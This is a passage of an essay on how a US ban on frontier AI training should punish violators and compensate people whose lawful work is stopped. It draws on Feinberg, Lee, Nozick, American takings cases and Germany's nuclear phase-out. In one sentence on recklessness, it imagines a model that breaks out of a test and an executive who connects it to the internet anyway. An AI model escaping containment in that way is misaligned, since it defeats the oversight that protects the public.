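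In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Feinberg distinguished penalties from punishments, a distinction on which Duff also relies. A football team that loses ground for being offside suffers a penalty, but nobody condemns it. In *Punishment as Language*, the philosopher Igor Primoratz quotes Feinberg's description of punishment as "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". The philosopher Nathan Hanna notes that Feinberg's definition of punishment includes both hard treatment and condemnation. Imprisonment involves both, because "the very walls of his cell condemn" the prisoner.

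The shame of imprisonment is conventional. A patient in an isolation ward may have less freedom to move than a prisoner, but nobody thinks worse of her. Another society might attach as little shame to prison, but in ours prison means disgrace, and Congress can't change that by declaring that it doesn't blame the people it imprisons.

Legislators who imprison people for breaking an AI ban therefore claim that breaking it was wrong, and the sentence should be no heavier than that wrong deserves. A short sentence might be fair if Ines cheated her rivals, but if she wronged nobody, any prison sentence would falsely condemn her.

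James Edwards, a critic of Duff's idea of public wrongs, argued in *Criminalization without Punishment* (2017) that the case for making conduct a crime need not derive from a case for punishing the people who engage in it. If an AI ban made unauthorised training a crime, for example, police could get a warrant to search a data center and arrest someone before a run finished. Many companies would also stop simply because they don't want to commit crimes. Congress could value both effects even if it saw no point in making anyone suffer.

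This helps supporters of a ban justify making the development a crime, but it doesn't justify the punishment. If companies will stop only because they fear prison, the government will sometimes have to imprison people, and it owes each of them a separate justification for doing so.

### Sentencing someone for harmless disobedience

Youngjae Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, proposes a way to work out what sentence such a person deserves. He thinks a sentence should be as harsh as the condemnation an offender has earned, and he divides her culpability into two parts:

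Total culpability = culpability for the act itself + culpability for disobeying

Two drivers who knowingly speed are both culpable for disobeying the law, but the one who knows he is driving dangerously deserves a heavier sentence than the one who reasonably believes he is driving safely.

Lee doesn't think disobedience is always culpable. He starts from Rawls's idea that people have a duty to support just institutions, but applies it to each law separately.

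One of his examples concerns export controls. John, an engineering professor, is working on military drones under a US Air Force contract. He lets two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, see the project's data. American law treats this as exporting weapons technology without a licence, even though the students are in the United States. John trusts his students, and he may be right that sharing the data does no harm. If so, he may have no culpability for the act itself.

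Lee thinks John is still culpable for disobeying, because he has taken over a decision that belongs to the government. Private citizens rarely know better than the government what will damage national security, so Lee thinks they should defy such a law only when they are nearly certain that the government is wrong. Lee based the example on the case of J. Reece Roth, a professor who received a four-year sentence in 2009.

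Ines resembles John, except that she may know more about her own model than any official does, which counts in her favor. But she is unlikely to know how the Chinese government would react to an unauthorised American training run, and if the ban is part of a treaty, that reaction is one of the dangers the ban is meant to prevent. She is therefore somewhat culpable for disobeying even if her model is safe.

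Lee says that culpability may approach zero if the government isn't credible, for example if a president uses national security as a pretext. But courts are unlikely to let a defendant argue that the state doesn't deserve obedience. Widespread disobedience can also reduce culpability, because a company that refuses to pay bribes when all its competitors pay them does more than its fair share. However, Lee thinks a government can use a law against foreign bribery to start changing that practice, and that people then have a duty to obey it. An American ban that was a serious first step towards a treaty might deserve obedience for the same reason, even before other countries joined.

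Lee's two kinds of culpability can occur separately, which gives four possible cases for AI:

| | She knew she was breaking the ban | She didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| She knew the run was dangerous | Culpable for the danger and for disobeying | Culpable for the danger only |
| She reasonably believed it was safe | Culpable for disobeying only (Ines) | Not culpable |

The developer who knew both things might deserve a very long sentence, and the one who knew neither deserves none.

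### How 20 years compares

Sanders and Casar defend their maximum penalty as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is roughly accurate, but it leaves out a lot.

U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2022) does set a 20-year maximum for one nuclear offence, which is willfully participating in, or knowingly supporting, a weapons programme of a terrorist organisation or of a state that sponsors terrorism. U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life for developing an atomic weapon for anybody, including oneself. The bill's maximum is therefore lower than the minimum for the crime the sponsors mention.

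Criminal penalties also apply to nuclear technology other than weapons. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to build or possess certain nuclear facilities, including power reactors, without a licence. A person who willfully breaks that rule faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if she meant to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation.

| US federal offence | Prison term |
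|---|---|
| Disposing of hazardous waste without a permit | Up to 5 years |
| Building a nuclear reactor without a licence | Up to 10 years |
| Knowingly putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury by breaking the waste rules | Up to 15 years |
| Helping a terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Up to 20 years |
| Breaking the AI pause or the superintelligence ban (proposed) | Up to 20 years |
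| Developing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits Ines much less well than it fits someone who deliberately builds a superintelligence she knows she can't control. If Ines trained her model during the temporary pause, her offence would be closer to building a reactor before the licensing office had opened. Yet the sponsors' summary gives the same 20-year maximum for breaking the pause and for breaking the ban, so Ines could receive a longer sentence than someone who knowingly exposed a worker to lethal waste.

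A defender of the bill might reply that a reactor, unlike the banned technology, can't kill everyone. That difference is a good reason to have a ban and enforce it firmly. It also makes disobedience more serious, since ignoring a rule that protects millions of people is worse than ignoring a parking rule. But Ines's project didn't risk killing everyone, and sentencing her as though it had would punish her for someone else's project.

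Another provision in Title 42 may be a better model. Someone who willfully violates a part of the Atomic Energy Act that has no penalty of its own faces up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if she intended to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Congress could set a maximum of about two years for unauthorised training and reserve a 20-year maximum for developers who also recklessly endangered people.

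Because 20 years is only the maximum, a sensible judge could give Ines six months under the existing text. But a prosecutor could still threaten her with 20 years, and many defendants would plead guilty rather than take that chance. Lee also warns that a conviction gives very different offenders the same label. The legal scholar Stuart Green has suggested dividing overbroad offences into a more serious and a less serious crime. Lee doubts that this would fully solve the problem, because prosecutors can charge the serious crime and offer the lesser one in a plea bargain. A separate offence would at least require them to prove the danger at trial before a judge could impose the longer sentence.

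### The engineer nobody told

Suppose a manager tells a junior engineer, Theo, that a run will use 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the bill's threshold. The company later extends the run to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, without telling him. Theo is trying to obey the law, but by keeping the chips working he unknowingly helps the company break it.

Under a strict liability offence, a prosecutor could convict Theo without proving that he knew, or should have known, about the extension. Such offences are easy to prosecute and encourage companies to be careful. But Lee argues that nobody can justify them as punishment for disobedience, because a person can't disobey an instruction without realising it. Theo's case is in the bottom right corner of the table of cases, where there is no culpability to punish.

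According to *The Expressive Theory*, a set of Pomona College course notes, Feinberg used his distinction between penalties and punishment to explain why we tolerate strict liability when the sanction is a fine but not when it is imprisonment. A fine can be just a cost of doing business, but a prison sentence would condemn someone for something they didn't choose to do.

The US Supreme Court discussed strict liability in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, took three tons of rusting bomb casings from a government bombing range in Michigan in daylight and sold them for $84. At his trial for knowingly converting government property, he said he had thought the casings were abandoned, but the judge refused to let the jury acquit him on that ground. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that when Congress writes a traditional crime such as theft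 into a statute without mentioning intent, judges should not assume it meant to drop the intent requirement.

The court accepted that regulatory offences, such as selling impure food or drugs, could be different. But it noted that their penalties are usually small and that a conviction does little damage to a person's reputation. Neither would be true of a 20-year sentence. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a reason to require proof that a gun owner knew his rifle could fire automatically. Judges would probably read a similar requirement into an AI law that didn't mention one, though Congress should not leave this to them.

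In the Heritage Foundation report, Gerard Bradley reaches a similar conclusion from retributivism. He thinks every criminal takes a freedom that others have given up to follow the common rules, and that punishment corrects this unfairness by restricting the criminal's own freedom. Theo took no such freedom, so punishing him would correct nothing. Ines knowingly kept a freedom that her rivals gave up, so Bradley's argument gives the state a reason to punish her, even though he mainly wants fewer crimes of this kind.

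An executive is harder to excuse than Theo. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. He had left the problem to subordinates, but he had the authority to fix it. His fine was $250. An AI company's chief executive likewise has the power to find out how large the company's training runs are, so a modest fine for failing to do so seems reasonable.

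Prison requires worse conduct than that of Ines, who knowingly broke the rule without endangering anyone. According to Tom's Guide, the bill reserves prison for reckless violators, but a developer can be reckless about exceeding the limit or about endangering people. An executive who suspects that a run will exceed the limit and tells his staff not to count is reckless about the limit. An executive who sees his model break out of a test and connects it to the internet anyway is reckless about people's lives. Criminal lawyers usually treat knowing violations as more serious than reckless ones, but this second executive did something much worse than Ines did.

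Lee's discussion of drunk driving suggests how to protect people like Theo. Most drivers can't measure the alcohol in their blood, so Lee thinks the practical instruction behind the legal limit is not to drink and drive. The equivalent for junior engineers would be not to work on large models at all, which would go much further than the ban. Companies, unlike drivers, can keep a running count. Congress could require a named executive to sign a statement of the total before the run and again whenever the company extends it. Prosecutors could then charge anyone who knowingly signed a false statement and wouldn't need to charge Theo.

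### Stopping a run without blaming anyone

A developer's innocence is no reason to let a banned AI training run continue. According to FindLaw, courts can issue injunctions and restraining orders to prevent violations of the Atomic Energy Act. An AI law could give courts the same power, so that a judge could order a company to switch off its chips without deciding whether anyone was to blame for leaving them on.

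If Ines refused to obey such an order, the judge could jail her for civil contempt until she complied. This wouldn't require a criminal conviction, because the purpose would be to make her turn off the machines, and she could leave once she did. The judge couldn't jail her this way after she had finished the run and deleted the model, because there would be nothing left to make her do.

Regulators could also withdraw a company's licence, seal its data center or make it delete the model. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Deletion suits AI particularly well because it removes both the danger and the company's unfair lead, although someone may have kept a copy.

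Dissolving a company is more drastic. It could protect the public from a firm that kept breaking the ban, but it also hurts employees who had nothing to do with the breach, and it is hard to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had lost most of its business and collapsed.

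Dissolution might not stop the work, because the engineers could join another company and someone else could buy the chips. A court should secure the models and equipment first, and dissolve the company only if nothing milder would work. If the purpose is to prevent further danger, the sponsors should also stop calling dissolution the "corporate death penalty", which makes it sound like revenge.

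### Quarantine

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso would replace retributive punishment with measures like these. They think nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve suffering, even for murder. Under their public health–quarantine model, which Caruso defends in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021), the state may restrain a dangerous offender for the same reason that it may quarantine a blameless airline passenger. It must restrict the offender no more than safety requires, treat him well and try to make him safe to release.

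People who believe in free will can still find this model useful for AI. It allows the state to stop a training run whether Ines or Theo started it. Under this model, the state would also usually treat both of them gently. Neither can train a frontier model without thousands of chips, so the state could protect the public by keeping them away from large data centers and otherwise leave them free to live as they liked.

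Critics object that the model could justify restraint without limit. A retributivist has to release a prisoner once he has served the sentence he deserved, but an infected person may stay infectious for life and could be confined for just as long. The state might also restrain someone who has done nothing yet. For example, an official might believe that a researcher knows how to train a superintelligence on cheap hardware. Taking away her chips wouldn't be enough, because she would still know the method. If the official thinks human extinction is at stake, he may regard even a tiny chance that she will use it as a reason to confine her forever.

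Pereboom and Caruso reply that the model gives great weight to liberty and requires the state to justify each restriction with good evidence. Those limits would prevent many abuses. But they depend on officials' estimates of danger, and the officials who make the highest estimates will feel least bound by them. It seems safer to quarantine the machines and keep the old rule that the state may not imprison people for longer than they deserve. The state then could not confine the researcher until she had at least tried to do something illegal.

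### Would any of this stop a company?

A fine won't deter a company if it is smaller than the profit from breaking the law, and it must be larger still if the company might not get caught. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from an illegal model and thinks the government has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the company. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, so a company with $50 billion in sales would pay at most $1.5 billion.

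Congress could tie the fine to the company's expected profit, but a start-up that had spent all its money on chips couldn't pay. Shareholders might then gamble, since they would gain billions if the model succeeded and could lose no more than they had invested.

Prison deters executives in a way that company fines don't, because a company can't serve an executive's sentence. This is the best practical argument for some prison terms, but it doesn't show that they have to be long. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that a high chance of getting caught deters people much more than a long sentence does. The studies mostly concern ordinary crime, and AI executives may behave differently. Still, someone with a comfortable life and a famous name has a lot to lose from a near-certain two years in prison.

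Congress could therefore deter more violations with inspectors than by adding 18 years to the maximum sentence. It could also pay informers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. A frontier training run needs many engineers, any of whom could report it. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent would cut the required fine from $20 billion to about $11 billion.

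Some developers would not be deterred by any penalty. A person who expects to control a superintelligence may also expect that no government will be able to arrest her afterwards. To stop her, the government would need to find her chips and cut off their power while the model was still training.

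## What is owed to people whose lawful work is stopped?

Most of the people who lose money because of a ban will have obeyed it. Suppose Ines stops her project on the day the law takes effect. She loses her job, her employer is left with chips it bought for a training run that is now illegal, and a patient somewhere may wait longer for a drug. None of them deserved this. The government may still owe them nothing, since governments often make blameless people poorer without compensating them. A new bypass can ruin a roadside café, for example, and few people think the government should compensate the owner.

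### The epileptic driver

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considers when people who are forbidden to do something risky should be compensated. In one example, an epileptic is forbidden to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance which epileptics would be harmless. Nozick accepts that other people may stop him, but asks "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" He concludes that those who forbid the driving to make themselves safer must compensate the driver. In a society that depends on cars, they might have to pay for his taxis.

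Ines is in much the same position, since her model was safe and nobody else could tell. But Nozick's principle of compensation covers only disadvantages compared with the normal situation, so a person can lose a great deal and have no claim. Nozick imagines a manufacturer who wants to use a very risky but efficient process. His neighbours may forbid it and owe him nothing for the lost profit, because he can still earn a living in other ways. If the process were his only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks they might have to pay him. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them.

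Nozick first tried to separate these cases by limiting the principle to important activities that almost everyone does, such as driving. He saw that this depends too much on how one describes an activity. The risky process is unusual, but it is also a way of earning a living, which nearly everyone does. He therefore relied on disadvantage instead, and admitted that he hadn't worked out the details.

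A frontier AI company is most like the manufacturer. It may lose a lot of money, but it can still sell its existing models and rent out its chips, and few other companies train frontier models. Ines is a skilled programmer who can probably find another good job, so on a strict reading she gets nothing. An engineer who has to leave the country when her job ends has a better claim to compensation.

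The normal situation also changes over time. A ban on driving in 1900 would have disadvantaged hardly anyone. Training a frontier model isn't part of ordinary life today, but using one increasingly is, and a ban on existing products would disadvantage a blind student who relies on one to study. A state will therefore owe more if it bans a technology after people have come to depend on it.

Nozick argues that the state may have a right to forbid something on the condition that it pays the people it stops. He is replying to those who object that the state either has a right to stop Ines, and so needn't pay her, or has no such right and should leave her alone. His reply is plausible, because most people accept that a government may take a farm to build a road as long as it pays the farmer. Nozick adds that the duty to pay discourages bad bans, since people won't pay for a prohibition that makes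 them only slightly safer and costs others a lot.

### Beer, cedars and beach houses

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. American courts have usually held that banning a harmful activity doesn't count as taking property.

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when brewing was legal there. From 1881 Kansas banned making and selling alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because he still owned the building and could use it for any lawful purpose, and because Kansas had never promised that its laws would stay the same.

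Kansas thought beer was bad for people, but nobody thought that about the red cedars in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Cedars can carry a fungus that does them little harm but ruins nearby apple trees. Apples were a major business in Virginia, so the state ordered the owners of some ornamental cedars to cut them down. A Virginia court let the owners keep the wood and awarded them $100 for the cost of felling, but nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that Virginia had to choose between saving the cedars and saving the orchards, and that doing nothing would also have been a choice.

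In *Miller*, Virginia was allowed to destroy blameless people's trees to protect apple orchards, so Congress can presumably stop blameless people's training runs to save lives. But the case is a better guide to what a state may lawfully do than to what is fair. The orchard owners gained a good deal when the trees were cut down, and Virginia could have asked them to compensate the trees' owners.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must pay when a regulation removes all the economic value of someone's land, unless older rules of property or nuisance law already forbade the use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots to build houses on. Two years later, a state law to protect the coast barred him from building there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. South Carolina eventually bought the lots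 and then sold them for building, which suggests that the state was less willing to keep them empty once it had to pay for them.

*Lucas* wouldn't help an AI company much. The court said that the owner of a nuclear plant might have to remove it without compensation if it turned out to sit on an earthquake fault. It also said that owners of movable goods should expect new rules that might make those goods worthless. Chips are movable, and a company can use them for other work. When a rule destroys only part of a property's value, American courts weigh the loss against the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and owners usually lose. A company would have a much stronger claim if it had obeyed the law and the government took its chips for a public project. (The forfeiture in the Sanders–Casar bill is different, since it applies to property connected with a violation.)

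### Germany changes its mind twice

German judges have drawn finer distinctions. In 2002 parliament decided to phase out nuclear power and gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances between plants. The law set no closing dates, but each plant had to close when its allowance ran out. In late 2010 a new government wanted to keep nuclear power until other energy sources could replace it, and parliament raised the allowances by enough to run the plants for about 12 more years on average.

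Three months after that law appeared, a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. By August 2011 parliament had cancelled the whole extension and, for the first time, set a fixed closing date for every plant. Some plants immediately lost the right to produce electricity.

Subsidiaries of the energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the new law. They argued that parliament was contradicting itself, because it had judged German reactors safe enough in 2010 and nobody had learned anything new about their dangers since. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but it upheld most of the law. Parliament had always known that a small risk of a terrible accident remained. Whether to tolerate that risk was a political decision, as the court had already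 said about Kalkar. Legislators could change their minds when an accident elsewhere changed what the public would accept.

The judges set limits on what public fear could justify. They said that a serious restriction of rights needs weighty reasons, based on dangers that people can realistically recognise, and that a change of mood will often not be enough to justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments. The law passed this test because an accident could do enormous damage, and closing the plants earlier removed 12 years of risk. By the same reasoning, a legislature that could point to a realistic danger could ban frontier training after an AI accident abroad, even if the accident revealed nothing new about its own companies' models.

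The companies also claimed that parliament had expropriated them, which under the German constitution always requires compensation. The judges disagreed, because in an expropriation the state or someone else acquires the property, and nobody had acquired the reactors. But a law that destroys the use of property can still be unreasonable if it does nothing to reduce the loss. The judges therefore considered each loss separately.

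| Loss | Did the state owe anything? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity granted in 2010 (about 1,800 terawatt hours) | No | Parliament had granted it as a matter of energy policy, and the companies had done nothing to earn it |
| Electricity from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce | Yes | Parliament had granted it to make up for ending unlimited operation |
| Investments made between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011 because of the extension | Yes | Parliament had encouraged them |
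| Profits the companies merely hoped to make | No | The constitution protects existing property and its use, but not business prospects |

The dates in the table run from parliament's vote for the extension to the government's announcement that it was suspending the extension. The governing parties had announced the plan a year before the vote, but companies that invested because of that earlier announcement did so at their own risk.

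Vattenfall couldn't use about 46 terawatt hours, or roughly 30 per cent, of the electricity it was allotted in 2002. RWE couldn't use between 36 and 42 terawatt hours of its allotment. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had spare capacity, and the judges found no good reason for treating the companies so differently. Parliament could let some plants run longer, help the companies sell their unused allotments on reasonable terms, or compensate them, though not necessarily for the full value.

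Parliament had until June 2018 to correct the law, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that Parliament's amendment had not done so. The government and the companies settled in March 2021. The German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* puts the total at about €2.428 billion. According to Clean Energy Wire, Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear business €42.5 million, and about €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity the companies couldn't produce.

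RWE's share from the government was €33.22 per megawatt hour for 25.9 terawatt hours, or about €860 million, plus around €20 million for wasted investments (RWE 2021). In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

Germany thus paid mainly for going back on the terms it had set in 2002. That seems a better basis for payment than the size of the loss, since the cancelled extension was much larger than the electricity the government paid for. Kansas had promised Mugler nothing, so he would probably have had a weak case in Germany too.

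### Investors

The United States has made no comparable promise to AI companies. President Trump's order of June 2026 requires no licences, but a president can't promise what Congress will do later. If German judges wouldn't let companies rely on a governing coalition's announced plan, they probably wouldn't let companies rely on that order either. So investors could claim very little if Congress banned frontier training now.

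Companies would have a better claim to compensation if the ban came after a licensing system had begun. Suppose a company gets a licence, spends $2 billion on chips and $300 million on a training run, and then Congress bans the run halfway through. If the company can sell the chips for $1.5 billion, it has lost $800 million because it relied on the licence. The government should cover a good part of that sum. It doesn't owe the $10 billion the company hoped to earn from the finished model.

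### Employees

These cases help employees less. American takings law protects property, which doesn't include a job that an employer can end at any time, and the German judgment was about power companies' reactors. Yet employees should have priority over investors, because an engineer usually has one job and little say in what her employer builds, while an investor can spread her money over a hundred companies.

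Nozick's principle works better for employees than for companies, because it directs help to people whom the ban leaves unusually badly off. An engineer who finds similar work within a month needs little, but a technician in a small town whose data center closes may need retraining and part of her old wage for a year or two. Germany's 2020 law to end coal power offered older coal workers payments for up to five years until they could draw a pension.

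Some help would cost almost nothing. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit for specialists, generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer after losing her job. Congress could extend this to a year for researchers who lose their jobs because of the ban.

Ines may miss the research more than the salary. The government could pay her to work on AI safety, which would also make her less likely to join a secret project or a foreign one. In the 1990s, the United States and its partners similarly funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills.

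### People waiting for a cure

A patient who might have benefited from AI has no claim under Nozick's principle, because the ban doesn't forbid her to do anything and it is normal to lack a medicine that nobody has invented. A court would probably treat her hope of a cure much as the German judges treated hopes of profit.

That is a reasonable legal rule, but it doesn't reflect whose loss is worse, since she may lose her life while the investor loses only money. The government can't compensate the patients AI would have saved individually, because nobody can identify them. It can spend more on other medical research and leave narrow medical AI legal. Neither would help everyone who was waiting, so legislators still have to count the deaths a delay might cause when they decide whether to have a ban at all.

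### Rewarding people who create hazards

Compensation can look like a reward for endangering people. The worst precedent is the British law of 1833 that abolished slavery in most of the empire. Parliament set aside £20 million for the slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. The owners deserved no payment, because they never had a right to own people.

If AI development were a wrong of that kind, the companies would deserve nothing either. But a legislature that justifies its ban without accusing careful developers of wrongdoing can't then use wrongdoing as a reason to deny them compensation. It can refuse to pay companies that broke the law or hid dangerous test results. It can also pay developers less than the cedar owners should have received. The German judges thought it important how far an owner is responsible for the reasons behind the restriction, and an AI company builds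 the hazard itself, whereas the cedar owners' trees caught a fungus.

Paying for lost profits would give investors a reason to fund alarming projects in the hope that the government would buy them out. Nozick's discussion of blackmail suggests a limit on what can be charged. A writer who discovers someone's secret may charge that person for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out of his book, but not the most the person would pay for his silence. An AI company may likewise charge for what it would lose by stopping, but not the most humanity would pay to survive.

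Even paying for actual losses can encourage carelessness. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1986 that investors who expect compensation have less reason to consider how the law might change. This is a good reason to pay less to people who had a warning. The heads of several leading AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so they have reason to think a ban is possible.

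But public controversy doesn't always count as a warning. Lawyers had disputed for years whether Germany's 2010 extension was constitutional, but the judges held that companies could rely on it. They also said that the formal introduction of a bill may undermine people's trust in the existing law. That date would be too early in the United States, where thousands of bills are introduced in Congress and most never become law. A vote for the ban in one chamber would be a fairer cut-off, and Congress could refuse to compensate anyone for chips bought after it.

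A notice period can also replace some of the compensation. The German judges preferred transitional arrangements to payments where possible, and the 2011 law let the last reactors run until the end of 2022. For AI, a long notice period could be dangerous. If Congress announced that large training runs would become illegal in a year, every company would have a reason to finish its largest run before the ban. A pause should therefore start at once, and the government should pay compensation in place of notice, for instance by covering wages for several months. It could still give companies time to end contracts and move their chips to permitted work.

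On Nozick's principle, the people who become safer should pay. A ban that prevented a global catastrophe would make everyone safer, so general taxation is a fairer way to fund compensation than a levy on the remaining AI companies. An American ban would also protect foreigners who paid nothing towards it, but a treaty could divide the cost among countries. Under the Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that damage the ozone layer, richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones replace those chemicals.
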